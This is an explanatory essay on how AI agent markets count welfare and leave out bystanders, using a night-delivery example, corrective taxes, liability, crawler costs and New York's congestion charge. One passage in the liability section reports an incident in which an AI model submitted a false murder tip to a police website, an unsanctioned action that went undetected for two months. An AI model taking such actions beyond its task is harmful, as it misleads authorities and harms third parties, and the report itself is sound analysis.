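# Externalities and People Left Out of the Welfare Objectives of AI Agent Markets

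## What an agent market's welfare objective counts and whom it leaves out

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In an agent market, agents search for goods, negotiate terms and pay on behalf of their principals, often with an agent on each side. Companies and academics have begun to build small markets of this kind. To compare these markets, they need a welfare objective, which is a quantity that rises when people are better off. They usually choose some version of the trading parties' gains, which leaves out bystanders, people who have no agent and people not yet born.

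### Surplus, and a delivery at two in the morning

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $8 to have a parcel delivered tonight, and the trip would cost a courier $6 in fuel and time. If their agents settle on $7, the buyer and the courier each gain $1. Economists call these gains surplus. The price changes how the surplus is split but not the total. At $6.50, the buyer would gain $1.50 and the courier 50 cents, which still adds up to $2.

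Call anyone whose agent takes part in the market a participant. If participant i gets things worth vᵢ and bears costs of cᵢ, then, summing over all participants,

participant surplus: S = Σ (vᵢ − cᵢ)

Payments between participants drop out, since whatever one pays another receives.

Now let the van arrive at two in the morning and wake the street. The residents have no agents in this market, which makes them non-participants, and between them they lose sleep that they would have paid $5 to keep. Write H for the harm to everyone else, with any benefit to them counting as negative harm. Then

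total welfare: W = S − H

For the night delivery, S = 8 − 6 = +2 and H = 5, so W = −3. The operator of a market with a thousand of these a night could report a gain of $2,000, while people taken together ended up $3,000 worse off. (Adding dollars across people is itself a choice. A household with little money may be unable to pay $5 for sleep it badly needs, and then a sum in dollars understates its loss.)

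Both delivery agents worked as intended. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. One example in the paper is a recommendation system that maximises engagement, as its operator wanted, but also increases political polarisation. Similarly, each delivery agent got its principal a good deal, and making either agent more obedient or more capable would not help the residents sleep.

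### Why the lost sleep is an externality

The economist Arthur Pigou described this kind of case in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Person A does a paid service for person B and "incidentally also renders services or disservices to other persons". A cannot collect payment from those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. Economists now call this an externality, an effect on someone else for which the actor neither pays nor is paid. It can be a benefit, as when a lamp at a private front door also lights the street, or a harm, as when a factory spoils a residential quarter; both examples are Pigou's. People put up too few such lamps and build too many such factories because they consider only the effects on themselves.

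Pigou's definition excludes producers of the same kind of service from the "other persons" affected. A rival courier who loses the job to a cheaper one does lose something, but when the loss comes through a lower price, the buyer gains what the rival gives up. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect that works only through prices, and in the simplest case it cancels out of the total. Lost sleep does not cancel out, because no one else gains the sleep.

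Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney (2020), in *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis*, define an externality more widely, as any influence on a third party that no economic, social or psychological mechanism brings into line with the general good. Such mechanisms include altruism and moral norms as well as prices. This matters for delegation. A human courier might cut the engine and close the van door softly out of consideration, which would prevent some of the $5 harm. An agent told to get the best terms has no reason to book the quieter, slower courier unless somebody tells it to. How much of this courtesy remains after delegation is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

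### The first welfare theorem and the assumption that fails

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics gives a reason to hope that a market which serves only its traders will still turn out well. Under the theorem's assumptions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no feasible change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, and that each trader is too small to move prices, knows what is on offer, and always wants a little more of something. It also assumes that nobody's actions have unpriced effects on anyone else.

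The proof is by contradiction. If some other feasible outcome left nobody worse off and at least one person better off, that person's new bundle of goods would have to cost more than their old one, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle would have to cost at least as much as their old one. In total, the new bundles would be worth more at market prices than anything the economy can produce, so the outcome could not be feasible.

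The night delivery breaks the step about what people would have bought already. Imagine that the courier stays at home and the residents pay $3, half to the buyer and half to the courier. Those two now have $1.50 each where the delivery gave them $1. The residents hand over $3 and keep $5 worth of sleep, so they are $2 better off than on the noisy night. Everyone prefers this, which means the delivery was not Pareto efficient. Yet the residents' purchases cost $3 less than before, which the proof rules out. They had not chosen this bundle earlier because nobody was selling quiet. (The payment is essential to the argument. Cancelling the delivery with no payment would raise total welfare from −3 to 0, but it would cost the buyer and the courier $1 each, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.)

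Even if every other assumption holds, and the town has hundreds of couriers and perfectly informed agents, it still lacks a market in the external effect. According to Fleurbaey and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1969 that competitive equilibrium would be efficient again if people could buy and sell every external effect, with each affected person facing a personal price. Here, the buyer and courier would sell a quiet night for anything above $2, and the residents would pay up to $5.

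Agents may well bring real markets closer to the theorem's ideal in one respect without creating the missing market. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to reduce the frictions of trade substantially by doing tedious market research and price-checking. Suppose that arranging the night delivery used to take $3 worth of the buyer's time. The trade was worth only $2, so it did not happen, and the street's residents slept undisturbed. An agent cuts the cost of arranging it to almost nothing, and the delivery goes ahead. Participant surplus, the usual measure of success, rises from 0 to about 2, but total welfare, which includes the residents' lost sleep, falls from 0 to about −3.

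### Deciding who counts

To claim that nobody is worse off, one must first decide who counts. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, April 2026) restates the first welfare theorem for economies with AI agents and includes that decision in the mathematics. Before any trading starts, someone must fix a welfare-status assignment, σ, which sorts non-human entities into four categories. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses for a principal and is not counted separately, since its costs go on the principal's account. An "agent", in Perrier's narrower sense, counts in its own right because it directs itself. A "welfare subject" counts because of something like sentience. Those who count are all humans plus any AI systems in the last two categories.

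Given σ, Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is efficient if several further conditions hold. Every right that matters to welfare must have a price, a fixed assignment or institutional protection. A delegate must serve its principal faithfully, or the gap must show up in the principal's budget. Nobody may manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation. Efficiency is relative to σ, so an allocation can be efficient under one list of who counts and inefficient under another.

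Perrier more or less agrees that little of this is new, since the classical theorem returns, with essentially the same proof, if every AI system is a tool and the rights stay constant. The framework is useful because it makes the choice of who counts explicit. Perrier includes humans by default, so the sleeping resident counts. Participant surplus leaves out every human who has no agent, and the theorem does not support that exclusion. People not yet born are a harder case because Perrier's set of entities is finite and fixed in advance, so they count only if whoever writes the model includes them.

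The resident's place on the list does not protect her sleep, though, and the efficiency result still fails to apply if an effect on her welfare is unpriced. Perrier notes that a failed condition removes the guarantee of efficiency but does not by itself prove that the outcome is inefficient. In the night delivery example, the $3 payment proves that it is.

A welfare objective has to specify what it counts as well as whom. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that we must settle what value is before asking whether a market can deliver it, and proposes replacing satisfied preferences with people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Either measure leaves out the residents if it is added up only over the market's participants.

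### What experimenters have measured so far

The best-documented agent market with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on the office Slack with no human involvement until the goods changed hands. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In the only binding one, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

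Anthropic recorded how many deals each person's agent closed, which items sold and at what price. It asked participants how fair each deal was, how satisfied they were, how they ranked their four bundles of trades, and whether they would pay for such a service (46% would). All these measures concern the people who were trading. They suited the experiment, which Anthropic built to find out whether agents could represent both sides, whether people would like the deals, and whether stronger models would gain the upper hand. Colleagues who swap a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls hardly affect anyone else, so H was probably close to zero. In a market for deliveries or freight, the same measures would leave out other people whom the trades affect.

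One result suggests that surveys are an unreliable safeguard. On average, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, yet people rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Participants did not notice the disadvantage even though they had money at stake and were asked about fairness, and outsiders are not surveyed at all.

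Simulated markets use narrower sums. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft-led test environment in which agents order meals and hire contractors for up to 100 synthetic customers from up to 300 businesses. Its key metric, "consumer welfare", adds up each customer's value minus the price over all completed transactions. It counts neither the businesses' profits nor anyone's lost sleep. Bansal and colleagues report that some models come close to optimal welfare under ideal search, where "optimal" means the highest attainable total for customers. The measures give the following results for a single night delivery at $7.

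| Measure | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction value, as in *Project Deal* | Prices paid | $7 |
| Consumer welfare, as in Bansal and colleagues | Buyers' value minus price | +$1 |
| Participant surplus | Gains of buyers and sellers | +$2 |
| Total welfare | Gains and losses of everyone | −$3 |

A study can measure externalities and still leave out everyone outside the market. *CEO Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which eight AI agents compete in one market, measures what it calls externalities by replacing one agent with a simple rule-based one and comparing the scores. An agent called Sol earned about $132,000 more on average than its rule-based replacement, but the market's combined score was about $90,000 lower with Sol competing. This is useful evidence of private gain at others' expense, but those others are all rival agents inside the market.

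A market's welfare objective can include unpriced externalities, at least in simulation. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) models a market in which Chinese hospitals sell data to AI firms, and defines total welfare as consumer and producer surplus minus those externalities. Rules based on informed consent or on exemptions for anonymised data do badly once the model deducts social costs such as the re-identification of patients, and welfare is highest when the buyer of the data is liable for harm. The size of those costs is an input to the model, so the ranking depends on how accurate the estimates are, but leaving the costs out would amount to estimating them at zero.

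### No agent, no price, not yet born

People drop out of participant surplus for different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Some people affected by an agent market have no agent in it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind propose auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of virtual currency and agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. They call the auction fair if no user would prefer another's bundle and leftover currency to their own. They concede that the scheme "presumes active participation" and would probably need additional mechanisms for people who lack an agent or do not want one in the market. This is a large concession because the test compares bidders only with each other, so an auction could pass even if its outcome kept a whole street of non-bidders awake. Requiring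 people to join in order to count also disadvantages those who would rather stay out.

Other losses go uncounted because the effect has no price, and this can happen even to people who have agents. Suppose a neighbour's agent buys groceries in the same market every week. The van wakes this neighbour too, and the loss belongs in H because the neighbour is not a party to that delivery. The agent can do nothing about it if the market does not sell quiet. A charge of $5 on each night delivery would stop the van even if no resident had an agent. Proposals to give everyone an agent therefore solve less than they appear to, unless the agents can also bargain over effects such as noise.

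People who do not exist yet cannot appoint an agent, answer a survey or pay for anything. Someone alive today would have to guess what they will want and write their agent's instructions. A price on a long-lasting harm such as carbon emissions can protect them, but people alive today set that price and decide how much weight to give a loss in 2100.

### "The law protects everyone else"

A market operator could reply that the market isn't responsible for people outside it. We don't expect a supermarket to maximise the welfare of the whole town. It serves its customers, while noise rules, pollution limits and the courts protect everyone else. This is a strong argument, because an operator has no mandate to weigh strangers' interests and knows little about them. A town council can prevent late-night noise by banning deliveries after eleven, without changing anyone's objective function.

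But the reply depends on the law covering what agents do, and Hadfield and Koh point to gaps. Few legal regimes hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control. A principal is usually liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority, and that boundary is hard to draw when the instruction is as general as "go make $1 million". There are also no registration systems to tie an agent to a legally accountable person. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own experiment that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

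Small harms spread across many people go uncompensated even where the law is clear. If ten households each lose 50 cents' worth of sleep, none of them will sue, because filing a claim costs more than 50 cents. The total loss is still $5, the same as if one household had borne all of it. Agents that make tiny transactions cheap will presumably produce more harms of this size.

The reply may justify an operator in building a market for its users alone, but it does not justify presenting participant surplus as evidence that society is better off. That claim holds only if H is small or the law has dealt with it. If the law adds the $5 to the courier's costs, the trip costs $11 against a value of $8, so the agents make no deal, and participant surplus and total welfare are both zero. An operator who relies on the law needs to show that some rule has this effect for each harm the market causes.

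## Charging for harm to third parties: corrective taxes and liability

The most direct way to add the residents' lost sleep to a courier's costs is to charge the courier for it. A town can tax each delivery in advance, or a court can award damages afterwards. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, is a charge per unit equal to the marginal harm at the best level of activity. Marginal harm is the extra damage that one more unit does to other people.

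### Deriving the tax

A delivery that brings $2 of gain and does $5 of harm should not happen. The harder case is a street that gets several deliveries a night, some of them well worth the noise. Let q be the number of deliveries per night, averaged over many nights so that it can vary smoothly. The first parcels are urgent (medicine, a part for a broken boiler) and later ones less so, so suppose one more delivery is worth 12 − 2q dollars to its buyer and courier together. Residents sleep through an occasional van but not through a stream of them, so suppose one more delivery does q dollars of harm.

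Left alone, the agents keep arranging deliveries until there is nothing more to gain, which happens when 12 − 2q = 0, at six. Adding up the marginal gains makes participant surplus 12q − q². Adding up the marginal harms makes H equal to q²/2. Total welfare is therefore

W = 12q − q² − q²/2 = 12q − 1.5q²

At six deliveries the participants gain $36, the residents lose $18, and W is 18. W is highest where one more delivery adds as much harm as gain, so 12 − 2q = q and q = 4. At four deliveries the participants gain $32, the residents lose $8, and W is 24. Going from four deliveries to six adds $4 to the participants' gain and $10 to the residents' loss.

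Marginal harm at four deliveries is $4, so the tax is $4. Agents who must pay it stop where 12 − 2q = 4, which is again four deliveries, even if they don't know that the residents exist.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list the common objection that a firm may treat such a tax as a fee and carry on. In this example, that should happen for four of the six deliveries, because they are worth more than the sleep they disrupt.

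### Where the money goes

The tax raises 4 × $4 = $16, while the remaining harm is only $8, because the tax on every delivery equals the harm done by the last one and the earlier ones did less. After tax the participants keep $16, down from $36, so they are likely to oppose it. The residents are $10 better off and the town has $16 to spend. Total welfare therefore rises by $6 (−$20 + $10 + $16).

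The derivation does not require the town to give the $16 to the residents. Faivre and Cen point out that revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the statute earmarks it. W is 24 whether the town pays the residents $8 or mends a bridge elsewhere, as long as the spending is worth what it costs. So a tax can correct the couriers' behaviour completely and leave the victims uncompensated. If the town does compensate each household for the sleep it actually loses, residents have little reason to shut their windows. A fixed payment to everyone on the street avoids this problem.

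### What the $4 takes for granted

The tax works under several conditions, each of which can fail separately: somebody can measure the harm and trace it to a payer, the tax base (the thing taxed) rises and falls with the harm, the payer responds to the tax, and the taxing authority can reach the payer.

The example shows how accurate the money value placed on lost sleep has to be. A tax of $2 leaves five deliveries and total welfare of 22.5. A tax of $8 leaves two deliveries and total welfare of 18, the same as with no tax. Any tax between zero and $8 is an improvement, so a rough estimate is much better than none. The margin for error is this wide partly because the example uses straight lines, and it would be narrower if the harm jumped at some threshold. It may also be possible to find the price by trial and error. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*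 (2021) simulated a market in which learning agents drew on a shared resource and a learning policymaker set prices. When the resource was scarce, these prices preserved it significantly better than the ordinary market equilibrium did. But a simulated policymaker can observe the stock of the resource directly, and a town has no comparable way to measure sleep.

Tracing is harder in a chain of agents. One order may pass from a buyer's agent to a marketplace's agent to a courier's dispatcher, with different companies supplying the models. It matters little whether the buyer or the courier pays the $4, because the price between them adjusts, but whoever pays must be identifiable. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose admitting an agent to a market only if it has an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The rule would also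 cover agents that other agents create. Choosing the wrong payer also has side effects. Faivre and Cen give the example of a tax on every form of model training, which could push smaller companies to use off-the-shelf models and skip the extra training that makes a product suit its users.

The tax base matters most when there is a less harmful way to do the same thing. Suppose a quiet van costs 50 cents more per trip than a loud one and halves the harm. A $4 tax on every delivery gives an agent no reason to book the quiet van. If the tax is $4 for a loud van and $2 for a quiet one, the quiet van is $1.50 cheaper, and even an agent that ignores harm to others will choose it.

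A tax charged where the harm occurs is harder to escape than a tax on the computation behind it. A van that wakes people has to drive down their street, so the town can tax it there, but the negotiation that sent the van can run on a server in any country. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water may prompt companies to look for the lowest rates, even offshore.

### When the seller has market power

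The derivation also assumed that the couriers compete. James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a full corrective tax on a monopolist can reduce welfare, because a monopolist already sells too little.

Suppose that one company runs all the vans, that each trip costs it the same, and that it charges every customer the same price. To sell one more delivery, it has to lower the price of all of them, so an extra delivery earns it only 12 − 4q dollars before tax, where q is the number of deliveries. It makes three deliveries with no tax and two with a tax of $4 per delivery.

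| Market | Tax per delivery | Deliveries | Participants' gain before tax | Residents' loss | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing couriers | None | 6 | $36 | $18 | $18 |
| Competing couriers | $4 | 4 | $32 | $8 | $24 |
| One courier company | None | 3 | $27 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| One courier company | $4 | 2 | $20 | $2 | $18 |

With one seller the tax does harm, and it would take a subsidy of $4 to bring about four deliveries. But a monopolist whose agents haggle with each buyer separately, and get close to the most each would pay, no longer has to cut everyone's price to sell one more delivery. Without a tax it would make six deliveries, so the $4 tax is right again. A regulator would therefore need to know how the seller sets prices as well as how many sellers there are.

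### Charging for messages and for clutter

Tomašev and colleagues propose two charges designed for agents. One is a micro-tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on the "Tobin taxes" that economists have proposed to calm financial trading. Sending another message costs an agent almost nothing, so agents may bombard one another with offers or poll a service thousands of times a minute. A tiny charge per interaction would make this expensive. Tomašev and colleagues add that such taxes have risks and downsides, but do not analyze them.

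The delivery market suggests what some of those downsides are. If arranging a delivery takes 20 messages and the tax is one cent a message, each delivery costs 20 cents more and the volume falls from 6 to 5.9. Cutting the volume to four would take a tax of 20 cents a message, and the agents would then save money by haggling less and sending the same vans. The tax also charges a buyer's agent more for asking ten couriers whether they have a quiet van than for taking the first offer, and it charges the same for a daytime delivery that wakes nobody as for one at two in the morning. A micro-tax makes sense where the messages themselves do the damage by clogging a service that others need, but it is a poor substitute for a tax on noise.

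The other proposal targets the harm more directly. Many agents look things up in shared databases, and an agent that fills one with duplicated text makes searches slower and less accurate for everybody else. Tomašev and colleagues would charge an agent a fee when it adds an entry, based on how closely the entry resembles verified ones already there. The agent would pay a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information.

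Similarity is still a stand-in for harm. Two laboratories that independently get the same result would write nearly identical entries, and the second is valuable because it confirms the first. An agent could also reword its duplicates until they looked new. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that wider use would need estimators of what information is worth for a given problem. Needing such estimators brings back the measurement problem, although here a computer can at least log every entry and search.

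### Simulated agents that do not respond

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both a transaction tax and a charge for harm in a simulated market called SWARM. Agents interact in pairs, and each interaction has a hidden status, either beneficial or harmful. The software uses signals such as progress on the task and how often somebody had to redo the work to estimate p, the probability that the interaction is beneficial. This probability is the "soft label", used instead of a yes-or-no verdict. With the usual settings, the two agents share an expected surplus of 2p − (1 − p), and the interaction does expected harm of 2(1 − p) to others. At p = 0.7, the expected surplus is 1.1 and the expected harm is 0.6.

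A parameter ρ (rho) sets the share of that harm each agent must bear. The agents follow fixed scripts, which make some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or adversarial. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each setting five times with different random seeds. They also recorded "toxicity", the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful.

| Share of harm charged to each agent (ρ) | Toxicity | Reported welfare |
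|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97 |
| 1 | 0.315 | −68 |

Aiersilan and Savitt describe this as a collapse of welfare with no gain in safety. Most of the drop comes from how the harm is counted, so it is weaker evidence against corrective charges than it looks. The payoff equations charge each agent a share ρ of the harm, so the pair together bears the harm once at ρ = 0.5 and twice at ρ = 1. The scripted agents behave the same way at every setting, so the harm stays at about 165 in the simulation's units. Surplus minus harm, counted once, is about 97 in every row. The figure of 262 leaves out losses to people outside the market, just as participant surplus does, and −68 counts those losses twice.

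The transaction tax did no better. As the rate rose from 0 to 30%, reported welfare fell from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. Some of the fall in welfare is again an artefact, because the payoff equations subtract the tax from the agents' payoffs without counting the revenue as a benefit to anyone. Still, the tax applied to good and bad interactions alike, and there is no sign that it discouraged the bad ones.

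The experiment does establish that a charge achieves nothing if nobody reacts to it. In a companion simulation where the acceptance threshold adapts, charging for the full harm came with 34% lower toxicity and 137% higher welfare than under a fixed threshold. Helou (2026) proves a similar result in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*. In that model, the party who bears the side effects pays another party to act differently, after first experimenting to find which payments change the other's choices. If the other party learns reasonably well and keeps exploring, the average shortfall from the best total welfare shrinks towards zero. Whether language-model agents respond in this way presumably depends on their instructions. A $4 tax will matter to an agent told to minimise the total bill, but it may not matter to one told to deliver the parcel tonight whatever the cost.

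### Crawlers and the sites that pay for them

AI companies already impose an unpriced cost of this kind on websites through crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, often to collect training data for a model. Each request costs the crawler's owner very little, while the site pays for the servers and bandwidth to answer it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because automated programs were collecting images for AI models (The Signpost, 2025). The Foundation also found that bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic (quoted by jsr6720 in *Robots all the way down*). Per page view, a bot used about three and a half times as much of that expensive traffic as a person did. According to the slides *Bot traffic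 at Wikimedia*, bots cost more to serve because they visit everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centres hold. People tend to read the same popular pages, which a nearby cache can usually supply from stored copies.

One response is to charge crawlers for each request. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site's owner sets a price, and a crawler that requests a page either agrees to pay or receives a refusal that states the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. The payment therefore goes to the party that bears the cost, which a tax does not guarantee.

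Companies that run crawlers could respond to a price. Willison (2025) points out that Wikimedia already offers its whole collection as bulk downloads, so a company that wants all of it has a much cheaper way to get it. Even a small charge per page might persuade the company to use the downloads instead.

The scheme's tax base and its tracing of harm to particular crawlers are weaker. A flat price per request charges the same for a popular page in a cache as for an obscure one that costs far more to serve. Site owners also have no reason to set the price at marginal harm. A newspaper will want to charge for its articles as well as its bandwidth, which may exclude a researcher whose visits cost the site almost nothing. The scheme can also charge only the crawlers it recognises, which gives crawlers a reason to disguise themselves. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg,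 2025) found that only some bots identify themselves to the museums, libraries and archives they visit, and that most of these institutions did not notice the bots until their own service suffered.

### New York's congestion charge

New York's congestion charge is a much larger test, with human drivers. Since 5 January 2025, drivers of most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) call congestion pricing a textbook use of Pigou's idea. They add that in practice it falls far short of the ideal, because it covers only some roads and times, often at a flat rate.

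In the first year of the charge, 73,000 fewer vehicles a day entered the zone, a fall of 11%, according to *ICYMI* (2026), an anniversary press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that entries were lower still after twenty months. Many of these drivers seem to have switched to the train or the bus. In *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used earlier data to forecast travel without the charge. Actual subway use was 6.0% above the forecast and bus use 6.4% above, while travel of all kinds inside the zone was nearly 10% below.

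The amount of harm the charge removed is harder to measure. SparkyData notes that the city's speed indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. Neither shows what speeds would have been without the charge. Cook and colleagues estimated those speeds using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other large American cities that stands in for an uncharged New York. They found that the charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster. It also sped up roads outside the zone, so many people who paid nothing had quicker trips. The gains outside the zone were small for each trip, but over so many trips they made up most of the benefit to drivers. Cook and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper put that benefit at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any use of the revenue.

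The air quality results show why early figures need caution. The MTA release cited a Cornell University study that found a 22% drop in fine-particle pollution in the zone. In August 2026 the city's Health Department concluded that the charge had made no difference to the city's air (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*). Virtually none of the measured changes were statistically significant (Spangler, 2026, *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*). The department also did not find the extra pollution that opponents had predicted along highways outside the zone.

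The charge also follows congestion only loosely. A car pays the same $9 whether it parks at once or circles all day. Passengers pay 75 cents for a taxi trip and $1.50 for a ride-hailing trip. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that these amounts are too low, since a taxi trip probably adds as much congestion as a private car trip. The net revenue, more than $550 million in the first year, goes mainly to public transport. The state and city have also committed $125 million to measures such as cleaner trucks, partly to help neighbourhoods that diverted traffic might harm. As with the $16 in the delivery example, someone had to decide separately where the money would go.

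### Liability as a charge after the fact

A company that expects to pay damages will count them as a cost in advance, so liability can have the same effect as a tax. Its advantages are that nobody has to estimate the harm before it happens and the money goes to the victims. If a court could charge for exactly the extra harm each night delivery did, the agents would stop at four deliveries and the residents would receive $8, the amount they lost.

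In practice, a court would struggle to tell which van did the extra harm and might split the damages evenly. Damages per delivery would then equal the average harm, q/2, and the agents would continue until 12 − 2q = q/2, at 4.8 deliveries. The outcome also depends on the legal standard. Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, but a negligence standard makes them pay only if they were careless, so couriers with quiet vans and considerate drivers would owe nothing and could still make too many deliveries.

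When an AI agent harms a third party, it is often unclear who would pay. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis. A court may ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct, or treat the agent as a defective product. Contracts between a vendor and its business customers can divide liability between them, but they do not bind consumers or regulators. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from arguing that the AI was to blame. The law does not settle who owes what when several companies' agents act in a chain.

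Damages also deter harm only if somebody discovers it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports, among other cases, that in July 2026 the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so the direct damage was small, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October coverage in Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). During those two months the police had no reason to think that they had a claim against an AI company, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. A developer that searches its logs and reports what it finds therefore exposes itself to claims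 that it might have avoided by never looking.

In the delivery example, if only one harm in four leads to a payment, couriers expect to pay a quarter of the marginal harm, and the volume rises to 5.3 deliveries, most of the way back to six. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by four, provided the defendant can afford it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. This addresses the problem of defendants who cannot pay, but the overseer still has to notice the harm. A separate penalty for late reporting would help, as long as it was large enough that developers did better by looking for harm.

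In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Victims could then claim damages from the developer, who can usually afford them and has the logs. The draft seems to cover cases like the false police tip, but it would not cover the night deliveries, because both agents did what their principals wanted. Unless the final text is broader than that description, the residents would still need a tax or a noise rule.

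## Putting a money value on harms that have no market price

A tax of $4 per delivery is right only if one more van does $4 of harm, and so far that figure has been an assumption. Undisturbed sleep has no market price, so economists estimate its value from the prices of things people do buy, such as houses, or by asking people directly. They use models to estimate the harm from climate change, because one tonne of carbon dioxide does a tiny amount of harm to nearly everyone for centuries.

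### House prices and street noise

Suppose two houses are alike except that four vans drive past one of them each night, and that house sells for $9,000 less. At 4% interest, the difference is $360 a year, or about $1 a night. A street of eight such houses therefore loses about $8 a night, the same as the harm assumed earlier for four deliveries.

But to set a corrective tax, the town needs to know the harm from one more van, so it has to compare streets with different amounts of traffic. Say the discount on each house is $5,000 where three vans pass each night and $14,000 where five do. The two extra vans lower each house's price by $9,000, which works out to about $8 a night for the whole street, so the tax should be about $4 per van.

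Real studies use thousands of house sales and statistical methods to adjust for differences such as size, age and schools. Their estimates can still be wrong, because noisy streets tend to have more exhaust fumes too, and the people who buy there may be the ones who mind noise least. Prices also don't reflect harms that buyers don't know about. And because a house price reflects the noise people expect for years to come, it may be a poor guide when delivery agents could reroute every van in town within a week.

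### Extra pay for dangerous work

The same reasoning gives a figure for the risk of death. Imagine that 10,000 workers each accept $900 a year for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of dying at work. On average one of them will die, and together they receive $9 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading. The figure is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* emphasises that it isn't what a human life is worth, and few of those workers would accept $9 million to die for certain. If each night trip has a 1-in-30-million chance of killing somebody on the road, the expected harm is 30 cents, which a town could add to the noise tax.

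Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Someone with a single job offer may take the risk for no extra pay, which makes the estimated cost of the danger too low. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, points to the scrutiny the method has had, including an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. That is good evidence that the figure isn't arbitrary, but more wage studies would not remove a bias they all share.

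### Surveys and the Exxon Valdez

House prices and wages can't be used to measure a loss to people who were never going to visit the place that was harmed. Someone in Ohio may care a good deal about an oil spill that kills seabirds in Alaska, but nothing they buy will show it, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

Researchers might survey residents on whether they would vote for a rule for quiet nights that adds a set sum to every household's yearly tax bill, varying the sum at random between respondents. Suppose three quarters vote yes at $10, half at $30 and a quarter at $60. The median household would then pay up to $30 a year. Counting a quarter of households at $60, a quarter at $30, a quarter at $10 and the rest at nothing gives a cautious average of $25.

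In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed American households for the state of Alaska and reported in 1992 that the median household would make a one-time payment of $31 to prevent another such spill. Multiplying that amount by the number of households in the country gave a total of $2.8 billion. Exxon paid for research that criticized the method.

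The best-known result from that research came from William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), who asked what people would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. People told that 2,000 birds were at stake offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. The value per bird therefore fell about ninetyfold from the smallest number of birds to the largest. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994) that answers like these express approval of a good cause, and that courts and regulators should not use them as prices.

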